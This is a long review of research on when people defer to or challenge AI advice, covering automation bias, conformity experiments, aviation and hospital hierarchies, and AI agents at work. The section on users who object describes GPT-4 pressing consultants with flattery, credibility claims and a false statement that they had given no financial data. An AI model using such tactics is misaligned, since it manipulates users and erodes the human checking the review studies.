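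The score doesn't show whether she was right to change her estimate. If the costs turn out to be $290,000, the advice cut her error from $90,000 to $50,000, but if they turn out to be $210,000, it raised her error from $10,000 to $30,000. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) therefore distinguishes appropriate reliance from reliance, which is only how often people follow the advice.

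Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, used yes-or-no predictions to measure whether people follow machine advice. Participants in Japan read short profiles and predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone would want a second date. They then saw a prediction, with reasons, from a simple AI model that was right 70% of the time, and could change their answer.

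On the income task, people who had been wrong switched to the AI's correct answer 59% of the time, and people who had been right switched to its wrong answer 51% of the time. On the dating task, the figures were 42% and 44%. People sometimes kept their own answers, but they were not much more likely to do so when the AI was wrong.

Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies of appropriate reliance. In 20 of them, participants answered before seeing the advice, and in 20, participants had no special expertise. A manager reviewing an AI employee's memo, by contrast, usually knows the subject but reads the memo before forming her own view. She then has no answer of her own to compare it with, so these studies may understate how much people defer at work.

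### Aversion and appreciation

For some years researchers seemed to disagree about whether people trust algorithms too little or too much. In 2015 Dietvorst and colleagues reported algorithm aversion in people choosing between an algorithm's forecasts and human ones. In 2019 Logg and colleagues reported the opposite, algorithm appreciation: people gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm.

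The type of task explains part of the difference. According to *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (Venerina, Koch and colleagues, 2026), people tend to prefer algorithms for objective questions and avoid them for questions of taste or morality. Tsuchiya and Baba's results fit this fairly well. Although their AI models were equally accurate on all three tasks, participants who disagreed with a single model switched to its answer 54% of the time on income, 43% on dating and 33% on reoffending. Some participants said they could not let an AI take responsibility for a judgment about a defendant.

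Experience matters too. The people in the 2015 research were reluctant to use an algorithm after they had seen it make mistakes.

Reviewing an invoice or a budget is more like the income task than a moral dilemma, so managers may be fairly ready to accept an agent's figures.

### When a language model is wrong

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) tested how often people accept a wrong answer from a chatbot. They ran three experiments with 1,372 people, who worked on seven puzzles in which the first answer that comes to mind is wrong. In a well-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

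In the first experiment, 238 people could consult a version of ChatGPT built into the survey, and another 121 had no AI. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, with a short explanation either way. People with access consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles and accepted 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones.

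The 80% overstates the chatbot's influence, since some of these people would have given the tempting answer anyway. Compared with the group that had no AI, accuracy was 25 percentage points higher when the chatbot was right and 15 points lower when it was wrong. If the chatbot affected only the puzzles on which people consulted it, its wrong answers lowered accuracy on those puzzles by about 28 points. Using the chatbot also made people more confident, even when they were wrong.

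People have little reason to try hard at laboratory puzzles. In the third experiment, half of the 450 participants earned 20 cents for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they were right. According to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, this raised the share of the chatbot's wrong answers that people rejected from 20% to 42%, so even these participants accepted more than half.

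Doctors do better than this, but AI advice also misleads them. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomized trial from 2025, 44 physicians in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six invented cases. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Half could consult sound ChatGPT recommendations, and the other half could consult ones with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

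About 70% of the physicians chose to consult the AI, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Physicians given sound recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed ones scored 73.3%. Their first-choice diagnosis was right 90.5% of the time with sound recommendations and 76.1% with flawed ones.

These averages appear to include the three cases in which both groups had sound advice, so the drop on the other three was probably larger. But the trial had no group without AI, so part of the gap may come from good advice helping the first group rather than bad advice harming the second. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a later trial with a newer model, found that warning cues raised scores by 7.6 points, so the problem can be at least partly corrected.

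An older experiment suggests that expertise only partly protects people from following wrong advice. Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, very experienced radiologists rated 82% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%.

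Experts may also gain less from the advice. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a language model's suggestions improved the diagnoses of less experienced physicians but not those of specialists, and much of the improvement disappeared when the model's output was biased. So the people who benefit most from an AI agent may be the least able to challenge it, which complicates giving junior staff a capable AI colleague.

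None of these systems had a human name, a job title or a place in an organization. If people already accept most of a plain chatbot's wrong answers, giving it a title can't increase that acceptance by much. A title could still do harm among people who check well, such as the very experienced radiologists, who correctly rated nearly half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion.

### When the user objects

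A person who notices a mistake may ask the agent about it, and the agent can then talk her out of her objection. Walsh's *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* describes a study of BCG consultants who used GPT-4 to decide which of a fictitious company's clothing brands to invest in. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts and examined what happened when 72 consultants questioned the model's recommendation.

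At first the model answered with more statistics supporting its conclusion. When a consultant pressed further, it apologized, flattered the consultant and promised to be transparent, but kept the same recommendation. When the questions continued, it combined claims about its credibility, more calculations and friendly language about working together. In one reply it apologized for the confusion and then told the consultant that "it seems you did not provide any financial data".

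Classifying the model's tactics doesn't show how often they worked, or how often the consultants were right to object. Downes, who writes about education and technology, doubts that the task had a correct answer. If the model's recommendation was defensible, it was reasonable for the model to defend it. Downes also points out that the model dates from 2023.

Unquestioned output may be a bigger problem than the arguing. The study included 244 consultants, according to *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026). If the 72 are those who tried to validate the output, about 70% never questioned it in the conversation, though some may have checked it elsewhere.

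The four kinds of challenge expose a reviewer to different amounts of persuasion. If she objects to the agent directly, it can argue back. If she compares its memo with the original invoice, or reports the error to a human colleague, she doesn't have to read its defense. The consultants had a harder job, because they couldn't find out which brand was the best investment by checking a document.

### Separating the label from the source

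People may follow an AI because its answers are convincing or because they know an AI produced them. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports a series of experiments with 1,401 people in total, one of which separated these two explanations.

Glickman and Sharot showed participants 12 faces for half a second and asked whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Some participants then saw an AI's answer and others saw a person's, and all could change their own. Glickman and Sharot told some participants the truth about the source and told others the opposite, which made four groups of 50 people. The table shows how often people changed their answer when the other answer differed from it.

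| Real source of the answer | Described as AI | Described as human |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 32.7% | 16.8% |
| Human | 31.8% | 11.3% |

Describing the source as an AI raised the rate at which people followed its answers by about 18 points on average, while actually using an AI raised it by about 3. People followed a human's answers almost three times as often when they believed the answers came from a machine.

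This is some of the best evidence that a label alone can change how much people defer. An employer can't use it to predict the effect of a job title, because the labels indicated whether the source was a machine, whereas an AI employee is openly a machine with a role. The AI description also implied skill. Participants read that the algorithm "was trained to perform the task", but the human was described only as another participant. Describing the human as an expert on facial expressions might have removed much of the difference.

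If the result carries over to office work, giving software a human name could make people follow it less on objective questions, because it would seem less like a machine. But Wiles and colleagues found a drop in accuracy among some managers, which suggests the opposite, so the two experiments don't support a simple rule that more humanlike software gets more deference.

Glickman and Sharot also found that an AI's mistakes can affect people's later judgments. They trained the AI on the answers of people who called 53% of the sets of faces sad, although exactly half were. The AI exaggerated this bias and called 65% sad. People called about half of the sets sad before working with the AI and 61% by the final block, even though they judged each set before seeing the AI's answer for it.

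This lasting effect depended on both the label and the source. The final figure was about 55% when people worked with an AI labelled as human or a human labelled as AI, and people who knowingly worked with another human showed no reliable increase. In the simple model of checking, a reviewer who picks up an agent's bias is less likely to find its errors (a lower q), however carefully she reads.

She may also not notice that it has happened. In another of the experiments, 120 people estimated what share of a cloud of dots was moving to the right, with help from several algorithms. An accurate algorithm improved their own estimates about as much as a biased one distorted them, but they thought the accurate one had influenced them more. The biased algorithm was off by 25 points on a 100-point scale, and it distorted their estimates by only about 2 points. The distortion was about 5 points among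 people who worked only with the biased algorithm.

### One person against a group

An employee may have to disagree with several agents at once, or with agents and human colleagues who have already accepted the agents' answer. The psychologist Solomon Asch did the classic research on disagreeing with a group. In 1951 he placed volunteers one at a time in groups whose other members were secretly working for him. Everyone said aloud which of three lines was as long as another line, and on most rounds the other members all gave the same obviously wrong answer.

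On average, volunteers went along with the group on 37% of these rounds, according to Tsuchiya and Baba. Asch also had 37 people write down their answers privately, and they made errors less than 0.7% of the time, according to *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026). Even volunteers who never gave in often started justifying their answers without being asked.

Psychologists distinguish two reasons for conforming. In normative conformity, people go along with a group to be liked or to avoid disapproval, as when a manager keeps quiet about an error so that she won't look difficult. In informational conformity, they go along because they think the others may be right, as when the manager decides that five colleagues can't all have misread the contract.

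Venerina and colleagues, who work at the Russian bank Sberbank, compared human and AI pressure in a version of Asch's experiment with 165 people. Participants answered 18 moral dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice one person to save several. One group was on a video call with six actors who gave unpopular answers to most of the dilemmas. Two other groups heard a single AI voice give the same answers, either with a short reason or without one. Participants answered aloud, then privately on a written form.

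On the video call, 56% of people's spoken answers differed from the ones they wrote down. With the AI, the figure was 2.6% when it gave reasons and 0.8% when it didn't. People hid their disagreement from other people but had hardly any need to hide it from a machine. One participant asked, "what is AI going to do to me?"

People still followed the AI when it gave reasons. Their spoken answers then matched the AI's nearly as closely as the other group's matched the six actors', and significantly more closely than when the AI gave no reasons. They wrote down the same answers in private, so they seem to have been persuaded. With only about 40 people in each group, the experiment can't establish that one AI giving reasons is as influential as six people, but the gap between spoken and private answers is too large to be due to chance.

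If the same is true at work, a private channel for objections would bring out doubts that employees hide from human colleagues, but it would help less when an AI agent has already convinced them. A memo like the invented Heath Ledger's, which recommends a payment and explains why, is closer to the advice from the AI that gave reasons.

Experiments with groups of robots have had mixed results. Brandstetter and colleagues found no significant conformity when they repeated Asch's experiment with robots, but Salomons and colleagues did find it in a different version, according to *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025). Vollmer and colleagues found in 2018 that children went along with a group of robots and adults resisted. Tsuchiya and Baba conclude from this research that people resist robots on simple visual tasks but follow them more when the answer is uncertain. One would expect this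 if machines influence people mostly through information, since people don't need a robot's help to compare the lines in Asch's experiment.

### When several AI systems agree

Tsuchiya and Baba mainly studied what happens when people get advice from more than one AI. They gave 260 people advice from one, three or five models, and each person made 50 predictions. How often people switched answers depended on whether the models agreed, and adding more models did not generally make them switch more often. The table shows how often people with a correct answer gave it up when the AI, or most of the AIs, gave a wrong one.

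| Task | One AI | Three AIs, one dissenting | Three AIs, unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 51% | 40% | 79% |
| Reoffending | 27% | 25% | 58% |
| Dating | 44% | 35% | 68% |

A single dissenting model made people much less likely to follow the majority. Asch found something similar when he gave his volunteers an ally. But dissent also made people less likely to accept good advice. On the income task, people who had been wrong switched to the correct majority answer 90% of the time when the models were unanimous and only 46% of the time when one dissented. When five models split three to two, the advice didn't significantly improve people's accuracy on any task.

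The researchers didn't randomize when the models agreed, so the unanimous cases differed from the others. When three models were all wrong about someone's income, the profile was probably misleading, and a person who got it right may have been guessing. Unanimous models were also more often correct, which gave people a good reason to follow them.

Participants' accounts suggest that they were responding to information more than to pressure. Asked whether the AI had felt pushy or pressured them, they gave average ratings of about 1.1 to 1.6 on a scale from 0 to 6. A few people did describe pressure, and one said that when the models formed a majority, "I felt I had to go along."

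Tsuchiya and Baba gave the three models names, photographs of faces and a conversational tone for another 88 people. These people switched to the majority's answer about as often as people did with the plain models (63% against 64% on income, 41% against 40% on reoffending, and 52% against 45% on dating), and none of the differences was significant. With about 30 people in each group, the study could have missed a moderate effect. Still, it is fairly direct evidence that a name and a face alone do little to make people defer to AI. This agrees with the pay-cut experiments, where people were no more likely to obey a more humanlike AI supervisor.

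Groups of agents may have more influence when a question has no correct answer. In *Multi-Agents are Social Groups* (2024), people discussed social issues with one, three or five AI agents. Some 18% of people with one agent reported a change of opinion, compared with 29% with three and 37% with five. These are only 5, 9 and 10 people, so this trend could easily be chance, but the researchers also found greater opinion change with several agents on their main measure.

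### A group in which the label made no difference

In an experiment reported in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026) found no sign that people treat a group differently when one of its members is an AI. Participants played ten rounds of a game in groups of four. In each round, every player received 100 tokens and chose how many to put into a common pot, which the researchers multiplied by 1.5 and divided equally. A player got back only 0.375 of each token she put in, so she earned the most by keeping everything, but if all four gave everything, each ended the round with 150 tokens.

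One player in each group was a computer program, which the researchers described as a human to some groups and as an AI to others. They had predicted that people would contribute less if told the player was an AI. Among 236 participants, average contributions differed by 0.4 tokens between the two conditions. A further, unplanned test indicated that any real difference was smaller than 5 tokens.

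That is strong evidence of no meaningful effect in this game, but the label had little chance to matter. Players saw only the group's total contribution, so they couldn't tell what the program had done. The program gave everything in some groups and nothing in others, yet people's contributions didn't differ significantly. Since they didn't respond to the program's behavior, it is not surprising that they didn't respond to its label.

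An employee deciding whether an agent's budget is wrong can usually see which part the agent wrote. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026), people communicated in pairs over 40 rounds and could judge each partner separately. They were less willing to adopt a partner's wording if they thought the partner was an AI, though the gap narrowed when AI agents made up much of the group. The study relied on people's guesses about which partners were AIs, and people may have guessed "AI" when they disliked the wording.

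### Copies of one model are not independent witnesses

Following several advisers who agree is sensible if they reached their answers separately. Suppose three agents each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently. All three will be right about 34% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7) and all three wrong about 3% of the time (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3), so when they agree, they are right about 93% of the time.

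If the three agents are identical copies that always give the same answer, that answer is still right only 70% of the time. A reviewer who treats their agreement as three independent opinions will think the chance of an error is 7% when it is really 30%. In the simple model of checking, she has underestimated p by a factor of more than four, which could easily be enough to make her sign without looking.

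Real agents probably fall somewhere between exact copies and fully independent advisers. If they act as copies half the time and independently otherwise, they are right about 76% of the time when they agree. That is much closer to the accuracy of one agent than to that of three independent agents who agree.

Using models from different companies helps only if they don't see one another's answers first. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) found that 12 language models gave in to a majority 13.3% of the time when its members had no stated identity, and 17.4% of the time when the researchers presented them as fellow AIs. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) found that three models tended to follow the majority of other agents under five different wordings of the instructions. When a reviewer sees that four agents have approved a payment, three of them may only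 be agreeing with the first.

Job titles could make this harder to notice. If a company runs one model as an "accounts analyst", a "compliance officer" and an "internal auditor", its staff see three roles that, among people, exist partly to catch one another's mistakes. Tsuchiya and Baba's study doesn't settle whether titles have this effect, because its three named advisers were different models and had no job titles.

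## What human hierarchies show about staying silent

People expect a title to make an AI agent less likely to be challenged, mainly because titles have that effect among humans. Junior staff often don't speak up about a senior colleague's mistake. The best records of this come from aviation, where investigators reconstruct accidents in detail and voice recorders capture what the crew said.

### Co-pilots and captains

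An airliner's captain and co-pilot usually take turns flying. Whoever isn't flying monitors the other and is supposed to speak up about errors. In *A Review of Flightcrew-Involved, Major Accidents of U.S. Air Carriers* (1994), the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US air accidents, reviewed 37 accidents between 1978 and 1990 in which the crew's actions played a part.

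The investigators counted 302 errors, of which 70 were failures to monitor or challenge another crew member's error. These failures occurred in 31 of the 37 accidents, and co-pilots were responsible for 54 of the failures. In 53 of the 70 cases, the NTSB had already named the unchallenged error as a cause of the accident.

Investigators found that 28 of 51 poor tactical decisions, such as continuing an unstable approach to the runway, went unchallenged, compared with only 11 of 73 procedural errors, such as skipping a checklist. The NTSB suggests that a co-pilot can point out a missed procedure without much argument, but questioning a decision may look like an attack on the captain's authority, and there may be no obvious moment to do it. If the same holds in an office, people will correct an AI agent's wrong country code more readily than they will question its doubtful hiring recommendation.

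The review has a serious gap, however, because the investigators could not tell whether a silent crew member had noticed the error. Accident records also leave out the flights on which somebody spoke up and prevented a crash.

Silence is also a factor in only a minority of accidents. The GAO, which audits the US government for Congress, looked at 169 accidents involving major airlines from 1983 to 1995 and judged that in about 15, the pilots had failed to use the teamwork principles airlines teach. One was the 1994 crash in Charlotte, North Carolina, which killed 37 people. The wind changed suddenly, the captain gave a wrong order, and the co-pilot did not question it.

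### Rank or workload

In 30 of the 37 accidents the NTSB reviewed, the captain was flying and the co-pilot was monitoring. If captains and co-pilots shared the flying equally, we would expect 18 or 19. *Effects of flight crew role assignment on aviation accidents and incidents* (Becker and Ayton, 2024) found the same imbalance in 841 accidents and safety incidents worldwide between 2000 and 2020. The captain was flying in 71% of them, and in 80% of those that destroyed the aircraft or damaged it beyond repair.

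They checked the assumption that pilots take equal turns flying by looking at 30 collisions with birds and other wildlife, which shouldn't depend on who is flying. The captain was flying in 14 of them, which fits an even split, though the sample is small.

A co-pilot's reluctance to correct a superior would explain the imbalance, but so would workload. A captain who is flying has to command the aircraft as well, which leaves less attention for decisions. Co-pilots also tend to have less experience, so they may miss more. Becker and Ayton could establish who was flying in only 841 of the 2,293 events they examined, and their data don't separate these explanations.

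A simulator study by Behrend and Dehais, which Becker and Ayton summarize, better isolates the effect of rank. In the study, 62 airline pilots faced a tailwind on approach that required them to abandon the landing under company procedures. Only about half did. Captains and co-pilots made similar decisions when they were flying, but when they were monitoring, captains were more likely than co-pilots to call off the landing. Co-pilots apparently judged the situation about as well as captains when the decision was theirs.

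In 2003 the US aviation regulator renamed the "pilot not flying" the "pilot monitoring", to describe what that pilot should be doing. Yet the share of events with the captain flying rose between 2000 and 2020. There was no comparison group, so the new name may have helped a little, but it didn't remove the imbalance.

Some co-pilots failed to act even when the captain seemed incapacitated. Foushee's *Dyads and Triads at 35,000 Feet* describes a 1971 simulator study in which captains pretended to become subtly incapacitated during a landing in bad weather. About a quarter of the flights "hit the ground" because the co-pilot did not take over. Because the signs were subtle, some co-pilots may have realized too late.

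Foushee also quotes a co-pilot whose captain climbed past the altitude that air traffic control had assigned. The co-pilot first mentioned it too quietly, then tried again and pointed at the altimeter. The captain then descended. The co-pilot wrote that the captain was approachable and "I had no real reason to hold back," and blamed a habit, common among co-pilots, of double-checking everything before saying anything to a captain.

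### Concerns that came too late or went unheard

In *Safety voice and safety listening during aviation accidents*, Noort, Reader and Gillespie (2021) analyzed cockpit transcripts from 172 accidents and found that crews had raised a safety concern in all but two. They conclude that researchers have been wrong to assume that the main problem is that people don't speak up.

The finding is weaker evidence against the older view than it sounds, because Noort and colleagues counted any mention of a hazard by any member of the flight crew, including the captain. They counted remarks about birds near the runway and a co-pilot's announcement that the engines were failing, neither of which challenges a superior's decision. A co-pilot might raise three hazards and still not mention the captain's worst mistake. Many of the concerns also came too late to help.

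The transcripts do show clearly how a weak challenge fails. Before the crash of TWA flight 514, which was flying too low, the co-pilot remarked, "I hate the altitude jumping around". The captain, who was trying to see the ground, did not acknowledge the remark. In 33 of the accidents, crew members repeatedly ignored or rejected one another's concerns. Junior crew spoke up less in those accidents, although this pattern explained under 5% of the variation between accidents in how much they spoke up.

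National attitudes to rank seem to matter too. Junior crew raised fewer concerns at airlines from countries where people more readily accept unequal power. Noort and colleagues estimate that a 50-point rise in this acceptance, on a scale of roughly 100 points, made a junior's remark about 1.5 times less likely to contain a concern. They judged attitudes by the airline's country because they didn't know the pilots' nationalities.

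A later paper, *Safety listening in high-risk situations* (Pandolfo, Reader and Gillespie, 2025), looked more closely at how crews responded to concerns in 45 transcripts. Crews that engaged with a concern built a more accurate shared picture of the danger. So whether a challenge works depends partly on the person who receives it, and can't be judged only by counting how often people speak up.

### Wrong orders in hospitals

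In hospital experiments, researchers can plant an error, so they know there was something to challenge. In a 1966 experiment, the psychiatrist Charles Hofling and colleagues had a stranger claiming to be a doctor phone 22 nurses on duty and order twice the maximum daily dose of an unfamiliar drug. The limit was printed on the label. All but one set out to give the drug, and an observer stopped them.

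Rank and Jacobson tried something similar in 1977, but the nurses could consult colleagues nearby, and the overdose was of Valium, a drug they knew. This time only two of 18 were ready to give it. The two experiments took place a decade apart and differed in several other ways, so it is impossible to say which difference mattered most. Still, nurses did not automatically obey a doctor's order when they knew enough to see the mistake and could talk it over.

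A senior person's manner can also greatly affect whether juniors speak up. In a randomized trial published in 2014, Barzallo Salazar and colleagues had 55 medical students assist a surgeon in a simulated operation. The surgeon, who had the same title throughout, encouraged some students to speak up, discouraged others, and then made a planned mistake. In the encouraged group, 82% challenged the mistake, compared with 30% in the discouraged group.

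Those percentages don't show how firmly people objected. In *Facing hierarchy*, a study of eight trainee obstetricians, a supervising physician made a decision that endangered a simulated mother and fetus. The trainees responded in three ways, including just reporting the clinical facts and arranging the facts to sway the supervisor without openly disagreeing.

*Maybe I'm not that approachable* describes a simulation, run 13 times with 39 participants, in which obstetricians deliberately made clinical errors or behaved unprofessionally at five points. *The patient is awake and we need to stay calm* reports a similar simulation, in which team members often just stepped back or asked whether there was another option. This surprised many of the senior doctors, who had expected such serious errors to provoke an open challenge. A few admitted that a tired or stressed leader could easily miss such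 hints.

Simulations may also make challenging look easier than it is. In *A behavioural study of obedience in health professional students*, the staff running the exercise wondered whether the actors playing doctors had been so mild that students spoke up when they otherwise wouldn't have.

Hints would probably work differently on an AI agent. An employee who thinks the agent's first option is wrong, but only asks whether there is another, will likely get a list of options. The agent may not register her objection, and the people who could fix the problem may not hear of it. Nobody has tested this with agents that have job titles.

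### What Milgram's conditions add

Stanley Milgram's experiments of 1961 and 1962 are the usual evidence that people obey authority. An experimenter told each participant to give a "learner" stronger and stronger electric shocks for wrong answers. The learner was an actor and the shocks were fake. In the best-known version, 25 of 40 people continued to the maximum of 450 volts.

Milgram ran many other versions. Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014) combined 21 of them in *Meta-Milgram* and found that 323 of the 740 participants (43.6%) gave the maximum shock. The table shows how that share varied with the setup.

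| Feature | Obeyed fully with it | Obeyed fully without it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody ordered the participant to raise the voltage | 12% | 49% |
| Two other "teachers" refused to go on | 10% | 46% |
| Two experimenters gave conflicting orders | 20% | 44% |
| Experimenter left the room | 33% | 46% |
| Someone else delivered the shocks | 93% | 41% |
| A supposed fellow participant took charge | 38% | 44% |
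| Shabby office instead of Yale University | 48% | 43% |

These are raw comparisons between versions that often differed in other ways too, and some include only 20 or 40 people. The last two differences are not statistically significant.

These two features are also the closest to a job title. If formal status drove obedience, people should have obeyed less in a shabby office or under a fellow participant. After adjusting for the other features, Haslam and colleagues found that people obeyed *more* when the authority was illegitimate, meaning a peer instead of a scientist. They warn that this result may be unreliable. Even setting that result aside, Milgram's data give little support to the idea that official position makes people obey.

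Two small versions of the obedience experiment suggest that being put in charge may matter more. In one, the experimenter was called away and put another "teacher" in charge of the voltage, and 11 of 20 people obeyed that person fully. In the other version, the other "teacher" had been given no authority and just suggested voltages, and four of 20 obeyed fully. Haslam and colleagues attribute the low figure to the lack of a clear order. People may also have been more willing to obey the "teacher" in the first version because that person was acting on the experimenter's behalf, much as an AI agent acts on behalf of whoever deployed it.

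The effect of other people's refusal is easier to apply at work. In Milgram's experiment, hardly anyone continued to the end when two colleagues openly objected. An employee who hears a coworker question the agent may find it easier to do the same, although Milgram's participants were resisting cruelty they could see for themselves.

Milgram's experiments are open to doubt because the experimenter often departed from the script and many participants suspected the setup was fake. The robot experiments modeled on his showed that people also stop obeying a machine sooner than a person.

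### Why employees keep quiet

Most workplace silence is less dramatic than this and often leaves no trace. In the 1990s Amy Edmondson, who studies organizations, compared drug errors in eight hospital units. She expected the better-led units to have fewer errors, but they had higher recorded error rates, probably because their nurses were more willing to report and discuss mistakes.

A unit that makes 10 errors and reports eight of them appears to make more errors than one that makes 20 and reports four. If an employer gives its AI agent a title and then sees fewer error reports, it therefore can't tell from the reports alone whether the agent has improved or staff are reporting fewer of the errors they see. To find out, it would have to check a sample of the agent's work independently.

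Edmondson later used the term "psychological safety" for a team's shared belief that its members can take interpersonal risks, such as admitting a mistake or asking an awkward question. In a 1999 study of 51 teams at a manufacturing company, teams with more psychological safety did more of the things that help teams learn, including discussing errors. This was a correlation, so handling errors well may also have made teams feel safer.

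People can stay quiet even under a reasonable boss. In *Implicit Voice Theories*, Detert and Edmondson (2011) identified five beliefs that lead employees to censor themselves: that the boss will take criticism of existing practices personally, that they need solid data or a solution before raising a problem, that they shouldn't go over the boss's head, that they shouldn't embarrass the boss in public, and that speaking up will hurt their careers. People often apply these beliefs without checking whether they fit their own boss, rather like the co-pilot who hesitated to correct an approachable captain.

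### How far this applies to an AI agent

Nearly all of this research is about juniors challenging seniors, but employers usually place an AI employee below the person who reviews it. A manager checking an AI direct report is like a captain monitoring a co-pilot, which is the safer arrangement in Becker and Ayton's data. Research on hierarchy would therefore predict that managers readily challenge AI employees. But in the experiment by Wiles and colleagues, some managers checked ALEX-3's work less well even though it was their direct report. Fear of a superior can't explain that result, unless the managers feared someone other than ALEX-3.

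An AI agent also can't resent a challenge, hold a grudge or write a bad reference. That should remove one of the main reasons people stay silent, and some direct evidence suggests it does. In the experiment by Venerina and colleagues, people often hid their disagreement from a group of humans but almost never from an AI. This difference shrinks if the agent's output feeds into performance reviews.

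Lack of knowledge also keeps people silent, and this cause carries over to AI agents much better. Co-pilots defer partly because captains usually know more, and the nurses in Hofling's study had never seen the drug before. An employee reviewing a capable agent's work in an unfamiliar area has the same problem, whether or not the agent can take offense.

People also stay silent when they feel that speaking up is pointless. Crew members said less after others had ignored them, and an employee whose reports never change the agent's output has a similar reason to stop making them. This is an inference from human crews, and an agent that visibly improved after each correction might encourage people to speak up.

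People have more reason to fear the human manager who championed the agent, because that manager can resent criticism and write their references. The first belief Detert and Edmondson describe, that bosses take criticism of existing practices personally, fits this case closely because using the agent is a practice the boss has publicly backed.

Employees could plausibly hold back for this reason, but no published experiment seems to have tested it. The closest evidence is that the group of managers who checked ALEX-3's work less well were also more likely to have bosses who encouraged them to use AI, though being encouraged to use AI is different from being punished for criticizing it.

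A proper test would give all reviewers the same agent and the same planted errors, but vary whether they believed their boss had chosen the agent and whether the boss could see their objections. If fear of the boss keeps reviewers silent, they should find just as many errors in every version but report fewer when the boss chose the agent and can see their objections. If they found fewer errors when the boss chose the agent, even when the boss couldn't see their objections, the cause would have to be something else, such as trust in the boss's judgment.

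## What happens where agents already work

Most of the experiments lasted less than an hour, which is too short for anyone to get used to an AI agent or tired of it. Interviews and work records cover months of real use. But employers rarely run the same agent with and without a title, so this evidence shows how people challenge agents more clearly than it shows the effect of a title.

### Who may correct whom

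*Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (Qadri, Denton and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 17 people from 11 teams who had worked with an agent called Team Agent for between a week and five months. The researchers work at Google and describe the setting only as a large technology company. Some of them built the agent, but a separate group ran the interviews. Team Agent had its own account, read the team's chat and documents, filed bug reports, scheduled meetings and messaged people unprompted. Its instructions were to be friendly, so that people would treat it as a teammate.

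The agent had no formal rank, and participants disagreed about its status. One said that some people "don't really like getting told what to do by an agent", and others called it a "failing apprentice" or a "talkative intern". But some wanted it to argue more. One participant said that a good technical program manager "will call you on your BS" and that the agent should do the same. A manager thought it might be useful for the agent to criticize the manager's own behavior in the team chat when no colleague dared to.

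The teammate role didn't make everyone uncritical. One participant started ignoring the agent early on, having learned "not to trust it", and another felt obliged to watch everything it did. Qadri and colleagues deliberately chose some people with good opinions of the agent and some with bad ones, so the interviews can't show how common either reaction was.

A system with no name or personality can be harder to challenge than a friendly AI teammate if the workflow puts it in charge. *From Tool to Agent* draws on 90-minute interviews with 16 workers in the United States: six in healthcare, five in banking, and five whose work an AI system scheduled or steered. The doctors treated the AI's output as a suggestion, and overriding it was a normal part of their job. The bank staff had to explain the software's loan decisions, which they often couldn't understand themselves.

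In the third group, the software's output was the default. A recruiting director said that people usually went along with its recommendation and that "if you disagree, you have to explain yourself to the team". In the simple model of checking, having to explain yourself is part of k, the cost of objecting, and it applies even if nobody is afraid of the software. But the three groups did different kinds of work, which may also partly explain why their interviews differed.

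Crew members at a multinational chain overrode the scheduling system without reporting what was wrong with it. After someone visited to check whether they were following the system, they followed it for a while and then went back to doing what they preferred.

An employee may also have to challenge a colleague who passes on the AI's answer. For *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?*, Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 Microsoft employees and surveyed another 1,534. Of the 991 usable answers about good and bad ways to use AI at work, 17% included objections to coworkers who treat the model's answer as final. One respondent with legal expertise found it insulting when people argued with them about the law based on an AI's analysis.

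The survey also asked respondents how important 75 qualities were in a coworker. About half rated them for a human and the rest for an AI. Respondents considered it more important for an AI than for a human to resist automatic agreement and be open about its reasoning and limits, but less important for it to take ownership of the result. Many of those who explained their ratings of qualities like ownership for an AI said that people had to remain accountable.

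Respondents who felt that AI was more like a coworker cared about as much as others, and perhaps slightly more, about being able to inspect its work. The difference was about 0.05 points on a five-point scale for each step toward "coworker". But only about one in ten invited employees answered, and what they say they want may not predict how carefully they check.

### Overriding an AI for the sake of appearances

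People may override an AI because someone is watching. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (Almog, 2025) tested this using data from 449 freelancers hired through Upwork, an online labor market. Each worker sorted 50 blurred images into 16 categories, such as "bear" and "oven". After each choice, the worker saw a recommendation from an AI that was right 85% of the time, and could switch to it if the two differed.

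A human resources specialist then scored the workers, and a better score improved their chance of being invited back at double the pay. The specialist saw how accurate each worker had been and, for a randomly chosen two-thirds of them, also how often they had switched to the AI's answer. Almog told each worker what the specialist would see, and that the specialist had been told to judge only how accurate that worker would be if they did the same AI-assisted job again.

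| | AI use private | AI use visible |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's answer, all images | 30.5% | 26.2% |
| Switched when the AI disagreed | 64% | 56% |
| Final answers correct | 79.1% | 76.4% |

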